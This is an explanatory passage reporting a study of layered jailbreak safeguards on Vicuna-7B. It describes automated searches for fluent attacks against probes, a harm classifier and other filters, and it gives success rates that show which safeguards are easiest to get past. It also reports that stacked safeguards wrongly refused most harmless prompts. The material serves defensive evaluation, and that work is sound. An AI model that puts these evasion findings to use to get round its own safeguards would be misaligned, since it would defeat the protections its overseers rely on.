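Here $s_i$ is the standard deviation of safeguard $i$'s results, counting a miss as 1 and a block as 0. Two safeguards that each miss 30% of attacks would together miss 9% if their failures were independent, but about 22% if their failures had a correlation of 0.6.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards, mainly on Vicuna-7B. Two were linear probes, one on a middle layer and one on an early layer. The others included a separate language model that classifies text as harmful, a filter for improbable text and a system prompt that encourages refusal. None was a circuit breaker. They used an automated search to generate fluent attacks against each safeguard separately, then against several combinations.

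The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests but none of the 300 prompts designed to evade it. It also did little against attacks that did not target it. Prompts found by searching against the undefended model succeeded 75% of the time with the probe and 76% without it. Bailey and colleagues' probes did much better on ordinary jailbreaks, but they ran on a different model, and the best of them checked the reply, whereas this one checked only the prompt. The early-layer probe was worse than the middle-layer one. It distinguished two collections of harmless text better than it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

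| Safeguards on Vicuna-7B | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 26% |
| Separate harm classifier | 3% | 26% |
| All except the classifier | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, mostly because some requests were easier to get answered than others. Excluding the classifier, which blocked almost everything, the correlation between any two safeguards' failures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The successes of two independent runs of the attack on the model with no safeguards had a similar correlation, 0.62. Most of the overlap between safeguards disappeared once the researchers accounted for how easily the attack got the undefended model to answer each request. The study therefore can't show that particular kinds of safeguard share a flaw.

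The safeguards also worked less well in combination than separate tests suggested. Based on the separate results, 47% of attacks should have got past the six safeguards without the classifier, but 57% did. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, so the other five helped a little. Combining the two probes didn't help, since 75% of attacks got past both and 73% got past the middle-layer probe alone.

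The classifier's lead depended on the kind of attack. Against an attacking model that reworded the request, the classifier let through 19%, compared with 22% for the undefended model and 21% for the middle-layer probe. This attack made about a thirtieth as many attempts as the other attack and was much weaker overall, but it got past the classifier more often. The comparison slightly understates what the safeguards contribute, because attacks on them had the benefit of some extra search, starting from prompts already optimised against the undefended model.

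Representation-level defences could still be useful among other layers, since the study tested only small, old models and single messages, and didn't monitor activations during the reply, where probes have worked best. But a defender can't assume that a probe adds protection just because it works differently from a text filter, and its false refusals add to those of the other layers. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, all seven safeguards together stopped all 300 attacks. They also refused all 500 harmless test prompts, though the model already refused most of these without them.
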